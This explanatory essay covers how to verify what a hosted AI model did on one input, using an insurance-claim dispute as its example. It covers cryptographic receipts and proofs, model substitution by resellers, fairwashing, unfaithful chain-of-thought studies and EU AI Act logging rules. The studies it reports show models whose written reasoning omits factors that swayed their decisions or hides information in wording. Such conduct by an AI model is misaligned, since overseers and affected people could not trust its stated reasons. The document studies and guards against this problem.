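# Verifiable Records of What an AI System Did on a Particular Input

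## What it means to verify one AI output

Verifying an AI output means establishing, after the event, what an AI system received on one particular occasion, which model ran and what it returned. The evidence can range from a stored log entry to a mathematical proof. Auditors, regulators, courts, business customers and people affected by a decision may all want this evidence, but the computation happened on someone else's machines. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and a growing share of office software, are mostly too big for their users to run. Instead, a user sends text over the internet to a *provider*, the organisation that runs the model, and gets text back. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the provider's server may be faulty or dishonest, and the user lacks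 the computing power to check the answer by downloading the model and repeating the query.

Verification in this sense is narrow. A refusal can be a bad decision even if the provider computed it correctly and the insurer recorded it accurately.

### A refused claim

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted language model to decide household claims. In March, a policyholder claims for a kitchen floor ruined by water. She uploads a form and a plumber's report that dates the burst pipe to a single night. The insurer's software combines these with the policy wording and its own instructions, sends everything to the model's provider, and receives a reply that the claim should be refused because the damage came from a slow leak, which the policy excludes. She disputes the refusal in November, and by then there are four accounts of what happened in March.

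The claimant says she sent the plumber's report and the system ignored it. The insurer says the report arrived after the decision. The provider says that the model named in the contract ran normally and that any fault must therefore lie in the insurer's instructions. The regulator has noticed a rise in refusals and suspects that a cheaper model replaced the approved one over the winter. The insurer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A *verifier* is anyone who checks the evidence, such as the regulator, the claimant's lawyer or perhaps, later, a judge.

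Everyone in this dispute could gain from a false record. The claimant could win a payout by backdating the plumber's report. The insurer could avoid the payout and a finding of unfair treatment by deleting the report from the stored input or removing an awkward line from the model's instructions. It could also rerun the claim until the model returned a better-argued refusal, then file that one. The provider could charge for a large model while running a small one, or hide a fault in its service. The regulator has the least at stake, but if it had approved the system, it would look better if the record showed no problems.

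Testing the system in November would not settle much for the regulator either. Anchuri and colleagues mention *fairwashing*, in which a provider gives ordinary users a biased model and switches to an unbiased one during an audit. This can happen without the regulator noticing, so good behaviour during an inspection is weak evidence about a claim that nobody was inspecting.

### Five questions about one record

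The quarrel over the kitchen floor contains five separate questions.

1. Does the entry contain the true input, context and output? The insurer's file might hold the claim form and lack the plumber's report, or leave out the instructions that preceded both.
2. Has anyone altered the entry since? An employee might have edited the file after the complaint arrived.
3. Is any entry missing? The insurer might have run the claim three times and kept one result.
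4. When did its author make the entry? A file dated March may be November's work.
5. Did the named model produce this output from this input? The refusal might come from a different model, or from a person at a keyboard.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A log that nobody has changed since March may have been false when it was written. A valid proof that a particular model produced a refusal from a particular input does not help the claimant if that input lacked her plumber's report. Different techniques therefore address different questions. Careful logging helps with content. Tamper-evident logs, which let a verifier detect later changes, help with alteration, missing entries and time. Four approaches address the link between model, input and output: rerunning the model, spot checks of the computation, zero-knowledge proofs, and signed statements from trusted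 hardware.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model processes text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. Separate software, called the *sampler*, uses the logits to pick one token. The system appends that token to the sequence and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. Engineers call this process *inference*.

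The sampler usually picks a token at random, favoring those with higher scores. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the scores matter. Token i, with logit ℓᵢ, has a probability proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/T). Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. A number called the *sampling seed* fixes all the random choices. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes the method that most modern serving software uses. The sampler uses the seed to generate a noise value gᵢ for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and then picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. This gives each token exactly the intended probability of being picked.

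Suppose the model has written "Decision:" and only two tokens can come next, "refuse" with a logit of 2.0 and "pay" with 1.6. At temperature 1, the chances are about 60 to 40. If the seed yields noise of 0.3 for "refuse" and 1.1 for "pay", the totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the sampler picks "pay". If the noise is 0.9 and 0.2, the totals are 2.9 and 1.8, so it picks "refuse". Under *greedy decoding*, where the sampler always takes the highest logit, the answer is "refuse". An unlucky draw and a malfunction can therefore produce the same text, and a verifier without the seed and the settings can't tell them apart. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single different draw early in a reply can change everything after it.

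The input also includes more than the claimant's papers. The insurer's software puts a *system prompt* before them, which contains standing instructions that the claimant never sees. Small changes to this prompt matter. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to its coding tool's system prompt that told the model to keep its replies short. A later test showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. That same spring, a bug affected sessions in the tool that had been idle for more than an hour. The tool then removed the model's earlier reasoning at every subsequent turn, which made the model forgetful. The servers running the model worked properly throughout, so a check of the computation alone would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in what the tool sent to the model.

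### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Almost every scheme for protecting such records uses three cryptographic tools. The first is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of data. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same one. If the claimant and the insurer both record the hash of the plumber's report on the day she uploads it, neither can later pass off an edited version as the original.

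A *commitment* is a published value that binds its author to some data and can also hide that data. In a simple version, the author hashes the data m with a long random number r, publishes the result c = H(r, m), and later reveals m and r so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Without r, an outsider could test guesses at m. For example, someone who knows that m is either "pay" or "refuse" could hash both words and compare the results with c. If a provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) in January, it cannot claim in November that different weights were the January ones, and its competitors learn nothing about the weights from the commitment. For a long log, a Merkle tree is more efficient, with one hash at the top that commits to every entry below.

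A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the provider signs its reply, the insurer cannot change "pay" to "refuse" and still show a valid signature.

### What a signed receipt leaves open

With these tools, a provider could issue a receipt for every request, containing the model's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the time, and a signature over all four. Receipts would take very little computation to produce and are worth having, because the insurer could no longer edit the reply unnoticed and the provider could not deny having sent it.

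But the signature proves only who made the statement. A provider that ran a small model can sign a receipt naming the large one, and the signature will still be valid. The provider can also backdate a receipt, because the signer fills in the time. If the insurer ran the claim three times, it holds three valid receipts and may show only one. The input hash covers what the insurer sent to the provider, which may differ from what the claimant sent to the insurer.

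The problem is worse if the insurer signs its own file, because whoever holds the key can alter the entry and sign it again. Giving someone else a copy helps. If the claimant had received the signed receipt in March, the insurer could not secretly replace it with a different one in November. But the receipt would still be a statement from one of the parties under suspicion, so she would not know whether to believe it.

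### When the model served is not the one expected

A provider can sign in good faith and still be mistaken, so fraud is only part of the problem. Karvonen and colleagues cite two such cases from 2025, and the companies' own accounts give more detail.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2 for anyone to use. Many hosting companies sell access to the model, and in principle they all sell the same thing. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version in *tool calling*, the model's requests that other software do something, such as look up a policy. Moonshot measures this similarity in its *K2 Vendor Verifier* by sending 4,000 requests to each host and comparing the responses with those of its own service. The score combines how many of the host's tool calls match calls by the official service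 and how many of the official calls the host also makes. In the results of 15 November 2025 for one version of the model, most hosts met the 80 per cent threshold that Moonshot considers acceptable, but Groq scored 69.52 per cent and Nebius 50.60 per cent. At four of the hosts that met the threshold, more than a quarter of the tool calls broke the required format.

Because sampling is random, Moonshot's own service averaged only 84 per cent when Moonshot ran it repeatedly, so those percentages are better compared with 84 than with 100. A host that scores 70 is about 14 points below Moonshot's average, which is a real gap but less than half the 30 points it appears to be.

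The causes were mostly mundane. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a 2026 follow-up, attributes a significant portion of user-reported anomalies to wrong sampling settings. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, traces another set of failures to how the prompt was prepared. The program was dropping the marker that tells the model to begin its reply and turning empty messages into stray fragments of code. After the prompt template was fixed, valid tool calls in the test rose from 218 to roughly a thousand. Nobody had cheated, and these failures could have occurred even if the hosted weights were exactly right.

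Anthropic's case concerned its own model on its own service. Karvonen and colleagues describe a single bug that kept the likeliest tokens from appearing and produced Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes these symptoms to two separate faults and describes a third, a routing error that from 5 August 2025 sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The routing error affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. On 25 August a faulty configuration began to give high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which caused the Thai characters. A change to the sampling code deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token.

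The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic needed weeks to sort this out, partly because its standard evaluations missed the damage and partly because its privacy rules kept engineers from seeing the conversations users were complaining about. A receipt from those weeks bearing the name "Sonnet 4" would have been accurate even though the computation was wrong. A usable answer to the insurer's question about the named model therefore needs something closer to what Karvonen and colleagues call a specification: the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed.

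Some sellers seem to supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven of the 24 services they tested failed a fingerprint test, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those typical of the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The fingerprints are probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof.

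Substitution can also be an advertised feature. Anthropic's Claude Fable models run automated safety checks on each request, and a customer can arrange for blocked requests to go to a less capable Opus model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that usage records will be wrong if they list the model the customer requested, because the reply names the model that answered. If the block comes partway through a reply, the second model continues the first one's unfinished text, so both models wrote parts of the reply. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also cover attached files. Toxicology is among the sensitive subjects, so a poisoning claim with a laboratory report attached could conceivably trigger a check.

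That switch at least leaves a trace in the reply. The system card for Fable 5, the technical document published with the model in June 2026, described a different kind of limit for requests about building frontier AI models. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic stated that users would not see these limits and that the same model would respond, but less effectively. Fortune (2026) reported that the company withdrew the policy within about a day, after a backlash from researchers and developers. Under such a policy, a customer could hold a correctly signed receipt naming the right model for an answer that the provider had deliberately made worse.

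## How a record of one output differs from an explanation of the model

The claimant with the ruined kitchen floor will probably ask why the insurer refused her claim before she asks to see a log. A log records what the system did with her claim, whereas an explanation gives the reasons for the result. An insurer may be able to provide one but not the other.

### Four kinds of evidence

An *account of the model's mechanisms* describes how a trained network turns inputs into outputs in general. Researchers study the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers represent and how they combine. If someone changes the part that supposedly drives a behaviour and the behaviour stays the same, the account is wrong.

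A *local explanation* covers a single decision and names the features of the input that mattered most to it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe how a popular method called LIME finds them. LIME draws many points zᵢ near the input x and runs the model f on each. It gives each point a weight πᵢ = exp(−d(x, zᵢ)²/σ²), which shrinks as the distance d from x grows, with σ setting the width of the neighbourhood. It then looks for the coefficients w that make this total as small as possible:

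Σᵢ πᵢ · (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

The first part favours a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near x. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, and the features with the largest remaining coefficients are the explanation. If "days of leakage" has a large coefficient, a small change in it should change the model's score, and if it doesn't, the explanation is wrong.

*Stated reasoning* is what a language model writes about its own answer, either beforehand, as a *chain of thought*, or afterwards on request. Read as an explanation, it is an account of which considerations led to the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a test of this account that involves inserting a factor into the input. The reasoning fails if it omits a factor that changed the decision or mentions one that did not.

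A *verified record* describes one run. It lists the input, the model and its settings, and the output, with evidence that lets a verifier check them. The record is false if, for example, a stored document does not match its hash or a different model produced the output. If the output is a refusal, the record does not explain why the model refused. Mechanisms, local explanations and stated reasoning all concern such causes.

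### Where they come apart

Suppose the regulator had a perfect account of how the model it approved works, but the provider had quietly switched to a cheaper model over the winter. The account would still be true, but it would describe a different model from the one that produced the refusal in March.

Suppose an insurer's model refuses a claim because it mistook a pipe that burst in one night for a slow leak. All parties agree on the claim form, the plumber's report, the system prompt, the weights, the seed and every token of the reply, but nobody can say why the model made the mistake. The record still settles much of the dispute, because it establishes whether the report reached the model and whether the approved model ran. Anyone can also compare the refusal with the report and the policy wording and see that it is wrong, without knowing how the model works.

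The difference matters more when the provider is dishonest. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined that term for creating a false impression that a company's models are fair. A company can do this by showing auditors one model and users another, as Anchuri and colleagues describe. A complete set of verified records would expose the switch, because the users' entries would name a different model from the auditors'. But a company can also use a biased model openly and give respectable reasons for what the model does.

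Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that finds such reasons automatically. It searches for short lists of if-then rules that agree with a biased model and look fairer than it is, by minimising

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λK

Here error is the rate of disagreement with the biased model, unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable results, and K is the number of rules. A larger β puts more weight on looking fair, and λ sets the penalty for long lists. One test imitated a company answering individual complaints about a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. The complainants were 2,634 women whom the model had placed in the lower group, and its predictions for people similar to them were measurably unfair. With β at 0.9, the program found a rule list for each woman that gave the same result as the model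 and had zero unfairness.

Each list had to match only one disputed result, so this is less surprising than it sounds. Explaining a whole group with a single list was harder, but the best list still agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of cases while cutting unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), that such explanations also work for people outside the group they were built for, which makes them hard to detect.

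Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a person who receives a single explanation cannot tell that it is false. They imagine a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and blames their shoes. A provider can do the same by computing its discriminatory decision, inventing a second model that ignores the forbidden feature but gives this customer the same answer, and then explaining the second model. Such a model always exists. In the extreme case, it refuses only this customer and admits everyone else. For a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible models that ignore the forbidden feature would give her the same answer. The customer can check that the explanation fits her case and the decision, but the false explanation passes both checks.

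To catch the provider, a user needs at least two queries, for a pair of applicants who match in every permitted feature, differ in a forbidden one, and get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan looked for such pairs in the decisions of a neural network trained on German credit data. Swapping all four sensitive features changed the decision in 4.25 per cent of attempts, and swapping sex and status alone changed it in 0.27 per cent. They estimate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to reach 99 per cent confidence. If each pair is treated as an independent try at those rates, the numbers fall to about 110 and 1,700. Even that is more than a single claimant will submit, and the provider can limit how often anyone queries it.

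Explanation methods disagree with one another, so a company can sometimes mislead people by choosing among the available explanations, without inventing one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that does this to hide that it favours one demographic group. It tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with double the income, but not that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group.

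A verified record does not expose any of these tactics by itself, and a discriminatory refusal with a false reason attached would pass every check on the record. But the record does prevent the provider from inventing a new model for each complaint. Once the provider has committed to the model that made the decision, a verifier can insist that the explanation be about that model.

### Stated reasoning is one more output

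A language model generates its reasoning by the same process as its answer. A record of the reasoning can therefore establish that the model produced those words on that occasion, but not whether they describe what drove the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the reasoning as an output to monitor rather than as a true account of the computation.

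Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their software wrote two versions of each application that differed in one detail, ran both, and checked whether the model mentioned that detail in its reasoning when the decision changed. In the loan test, which covered 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it in only 12.4 per cent of its responses. In one example, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other.

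That figure is not a general rate of omission, because Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for hidden influences and discarded any factor that the models cited in more than 30 per cent of such cases. Many influences did appear openly in the reasoning. However, the software that checked whether responses cited a factor tended to count citations that human readers did not, so the true figure for religion may be even lower.

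The models in that test date from 2025. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports mixed results for newer ones. OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's, while Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning but less of it in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways the written reasoning can mislead. The model may have chosen its answer first and then written a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or it may encode information in word choices that look innocent to a reader. Each requires a different test, and none of the three leading developers publishes results for all of these tests.

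The insurer may also not receive the model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable models omitted their reasoning by default in May 2026, and that OpenAI's reasoning models returned only summaries. A summary only describes the reasoning, so the "reasoning" in the insurer's file could be two steps away from whatever produced the refusal.

A record that leaves out the model's reasoning can omit important information. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models exam questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 answers that followed the hint. About two thirds of the visible answers did not mention the hint. In most of those cases the reasoning did mention it, and 11.8 per cent of all 10,506 had no mention in either place. These shares are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", which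 miss paraphrases and can match by accident. The gap between reasoning and answer is still large enough to justify storing the full reasoning wherever the provider releases it.

Asking the model in November why it refused the claim in March is a poor substitute for a record of the refusal. The reply would come from a new run, with the old refusal as part of the input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists several reasons to distrust such a reply, including that models make things up and tend to give answers that please the person asking. Even asking for an explanation together with the decision can affect the decision.

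### A certified model and a single refusal

An auditor may also *certify* a model, which means testing it on a set of cases and confirming that it is accurate or fair enough. Cryptography lets the auditor do this without seeing the weights. The insurer commits to its model and proves the model's score on the auditor's cases. The insurer can then attach a proof to each decision that the certified model made it.

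In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that the certificate may be worth little if the provider knows the audit data before it commits. In their experiments, a model passed with over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data but scored under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, but the proof covered only a fixed set of cases, and the auditor wanted to know how the model performed on all the others. They found that six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing on data that are independent of both the model and its training data, which in practice means cases that the provider has not seen when it commits.

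The running example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. If its model wrongly denied thousands of claims but had still passed the audit, a claimant could receive a valid proof that the certified model refused her, even though her refusal was one of the wrong ones. Even if the certificate were accurate, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would be wrong about one claim in twenty, and the certificate would not identify which. General evidence about a model and evidence about one run therefore each have to supply what the other lacks.

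### Testing an explanation against the run

A record and an explanation are most useful together. An explanation of the March refusal has to be about the model that ran in March and the input it received, and the record identifies both. The verifier can then test the explanation with *counterfactual reruns*, changing one thing in the input and running the model again to see whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts.

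*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used the method to investigate thousands of odd behaviours in language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function that returns random numbers, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 runs. The investigating software tested whether the names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. After it renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost one or two dollars.

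The kitchen claim would allow the same treatment. Because sampling is random, one rerun would prove little, but the verifier could run the recorded input thirty times as it stood and thirty times without the plumber's report. If the model refused equally often both times, the report had little or no influence, whatever reasons the reply gave. Without a trustworthy record, the insurer could choose which input to test, and the result would depend on that choice. (The verifier also needs access to the old weights, a problem for the section on running the model again.)

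Rerunning one claim could easily miss a small bias, so a discrimination complaint will usually need records of many decisions. The religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found, for example, shifted approvals by less than four percentage points, and measuring it took 2,500 pairs of applications.

Evidence from Karvonen and colleagues suggests that looking inside the model cannot yet replace the reruns. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that translate activations into something readable. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. The tools usually detected both the feature in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them.

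### Proofs about explanations and answers

Le Merrer and Trédan ended by calling for explanations that the provider can prove, and ExpProof supplies one version. The company first commits to its model. For each customer it then returns a decision, a LIME explanation, and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the model's weights. The proof establishes that the company correctly ran the agreed explanation method on the committed model, and that the same model made the decision. An explanation computed from a different model, made up for that customer, would fail the check.

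A company could also cheat by redrawing LIME's random points until a harmless explanation came up. To prevent this, ExpProof requires the company to commit to one random number and the customer to send another, and the two together determine the draws.

For the neural networks that Yadav and colleagues tested, the company needed at most 1.5 minutes to make a proof, which was 13 kilobytes and took the customer 0.12 seconds to check. Those networks, and the collections of decision trees they also tested, are far simpler than a language model. The proof also guarantees only that the explanation was calculated correctly. If a refused claim is far from the border between paying and refusing, the model refuses every nearby variant too, so LIME's explanation is uninformative, but ExpProof would still certify it. Yadav and colleagues therefore offer a version that first searches for a nearby case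 with the opposite result and explains the decision from there.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme called *proof-carrying output*. An authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate, and an answer y to a signed input x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system returns its answer with a proof of compliance. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user commits the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the version of the proof checker and the time to an append-only ledger. The scheme doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the answer, or on whether any human could follow its reasoning.

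This suits tax computation, one of the three cases that Avni and colleagues worked out, but it suits the kitchen floor claim less well. A computer can check that the policy excludes slow leaks and that a claim marked "slow leak" leads to a refusal. But the parties disagree about whether the claim deserved that mark, which depends on what a plumber wrote. Avni and colleagues don't cover free-form prose, nor do they cover whether the inputs are authentic or the rule is correct.

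### Do people want records at all?

An obvious objection is that a file of hashes is no use to the claimant. She wants to know why the insurer refused her claim and what she could do about it, and data-protection law, covered in a later section, requires meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. On this view, an insurer with limited money for accountability should spend it on better explanations.

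The objection is right about what she wants, but even a true reason can be useless to her. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows this with the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has too much money and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules it out. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets exceed the limit. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again, and is refused again because of the home.

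Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models for refusals under seven sets of rules. When a refusal had several causes, checking whether the stated reason was true was no better than chance at identifying the explanations that could help the applicant. In 92 to 99 per cent of these refusals, the most capable models named facts that, if changed, could reverse the decision, but smaller models often failed to do so. Arunkumar V concludes that explanations should come from the decision function itself and be judged by whether acting on them works.

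The decisions in that study followed a fixed set of rules, so a computer could work out every way to reverse them. An insurer that lets a language model decide has no such rules. The closest equivalent is the model itself, run on the input from March, and only a reliable record can identify that model and supply that input. If the insurer tells the claimant that a dated invoice would have changed the outcome, she or her lawyer can ask it to add the invoice to the recorded input and run the claim again.

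## Laws and disputes that call for records of single outputs

Whether the insurer still has that record in November, and whether anyone can make the insurer hand it over, depends on the law. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). One reason for the Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. The Act gives some of those people a right to an explanation. It also requires certain companies to keep logs, though mainly for regulators and the companies themselves.

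### Which systems and companies the AI Act covers

Most of these duties concern *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the laws in the Act's Annex I already regulate, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit, deciding who gets public benefits or identifying people remotely by their faces.

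The kitchen claim probably falls outside both lists, so the insurer would not have to follow the logging rules. Annex III includes insurance systems only if they assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, and this policy covers a house. A public agency that used similar software to refuse a disability benefit would have to follow the rules.

The Act also uses "provider" in a different sense, to mean whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An insurer that builds a claims system on a hosted model can therefore be both the system's provider and its deployer, while the company that runs the model is only a supplier. Calling the Act's provider the "system provider" helps avoid confusion.

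The dates below are those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System providers | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | System providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | As for Article 12 |
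| 21 | System providers | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request | As for Article 12 |
| 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | As for Article 12 |
| 73 | System providers | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to the person affected | As for Article 73 |

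### Who keeps the logs and who can see them

Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Even so, if the Act covered household claims, an insurer that read the rule narrowly could delete the March entry in September, two months before the claimant disputed the refusal. The system's provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. A regulator in 2030 could therefore study the system's design in detail but find no record of what it did in any one applicant's case.

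Both retention duties cover only logs that the company controls. If the company that hosts the model holds the only record of which version ran, neither article requires the insurer to keep it, so the insurer would have to secure that record by contract. As amended, Article 25(4) requires the system provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and a breach can now lead to a fine.

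Article 21 gives access to authorities but not to the people affected by a decision. Those people can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which can ask for the logs. A body that enforces equality law must also request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the system's provider or deployer where necessary.

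Article 86 entitles the affected person to an explanation from the deployer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her the same right. Data-protection law often does, and it could also help the kitchen claimant if no human took part in the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about automated credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Without a record of the run, a company can describe only what its system normally does.

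Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A pattern of discriminatory refusals might qualify, but a system misreading one plumber's report probably would not. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline shortens to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for widespread infringements and disruption of critical infrastructure.

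Article 73 also bars the system provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes, unless it has first told the authorities. Patching the model on the day of the incident, for example, may destroy the best means of finding out what went wrong.

### Why most of these duties have not started

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. Its new Article 113(c) sets the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26.

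Articles 73 and 86 are in a later chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the amendment changes starting dates only for the duties it specifically addresses, so both articles have formally applied since August. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the two articles will have little practical effect before December 2027.

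Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer, because under the amended Article 111(2) a system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore keep using a 2027 credit-scoring system outside the rules indefinitely, provided it made no such change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

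This makes records of model versions important even for companies that want to avoid the Act. Hosted models change often, sometimes without the deployer's knowledge. If a lender claims in 2029 that its system is still the one from 2027, checking the claim will require evidence of which model ran in each period and a judgment about whether any replacement of the model was a significant change in design.

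### What Article 12 leaves out

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The full text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, limits these events to those relevant to three purposes, none of which is settling a dispute about one decision: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the system provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring in use.

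Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident, and it does not mention signatures, trusted timestamps, numbering that would reveal missing entries, or copies held by an outsider. An agency could record every refusal in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit and still comply with the wording. Article 15 does require resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but an authorised employee may have the most reason to change an awkward entry.

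For most systems, Article 12 also leaves open what an entry must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watchlist. Article 12(3) sets four minimum contents for its logs:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
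- the identity of the people who verified the result

A person wrongly stopped after a match could use this list to find the stored image, the watchlist and the officers who confirmed the match. But the list does not include the model version or the threshold score for a match, so she might be unable to show that a changed threshold caused the mistake. The article also does not require the system to keep the input of a search that found no match. If the police later deny that a camera ever scanned a suspect, the log may show only that the system was running at the time.

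### The logging standards

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. They are voluntary, but if the EU adopts one as a *harmonised standard*, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The details of a logging standard may therefore matter more in practice than the brief wording of Article 12.

Two standards are in preparation. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to become the harmonised standard. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, it covers how to implement logging and choose events through risk management, what monitoring the logs must support, what the instructions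 must contain, and special provisions for remote biometric identification.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that the European standard had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption of the international text. That is less than six months before the Annex III duties begin, so companies that wait for that text will have little time to redesign their logs.

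Neither VDE's list nor StandICT.eu's summary includes tamper-evidence as a separate topic. The detailed clauses may still cover it, perhaps under implementation, and iTeh Standards says the international draft addresses security. But if a harmonised standard had only a general security clause, a company could follow it, benefit from the presumption of conformity, and still have a log that its own staff could rewrite.

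### Should the law require tamper-evident logs?

The best argument for requiring companies to protect their log entries from the start is that they cannot do so retroactively after a complaint, though they can still add an explanation then. If the law leaves the choice to companies, those with the most to hide are the least likely to protect their logs.

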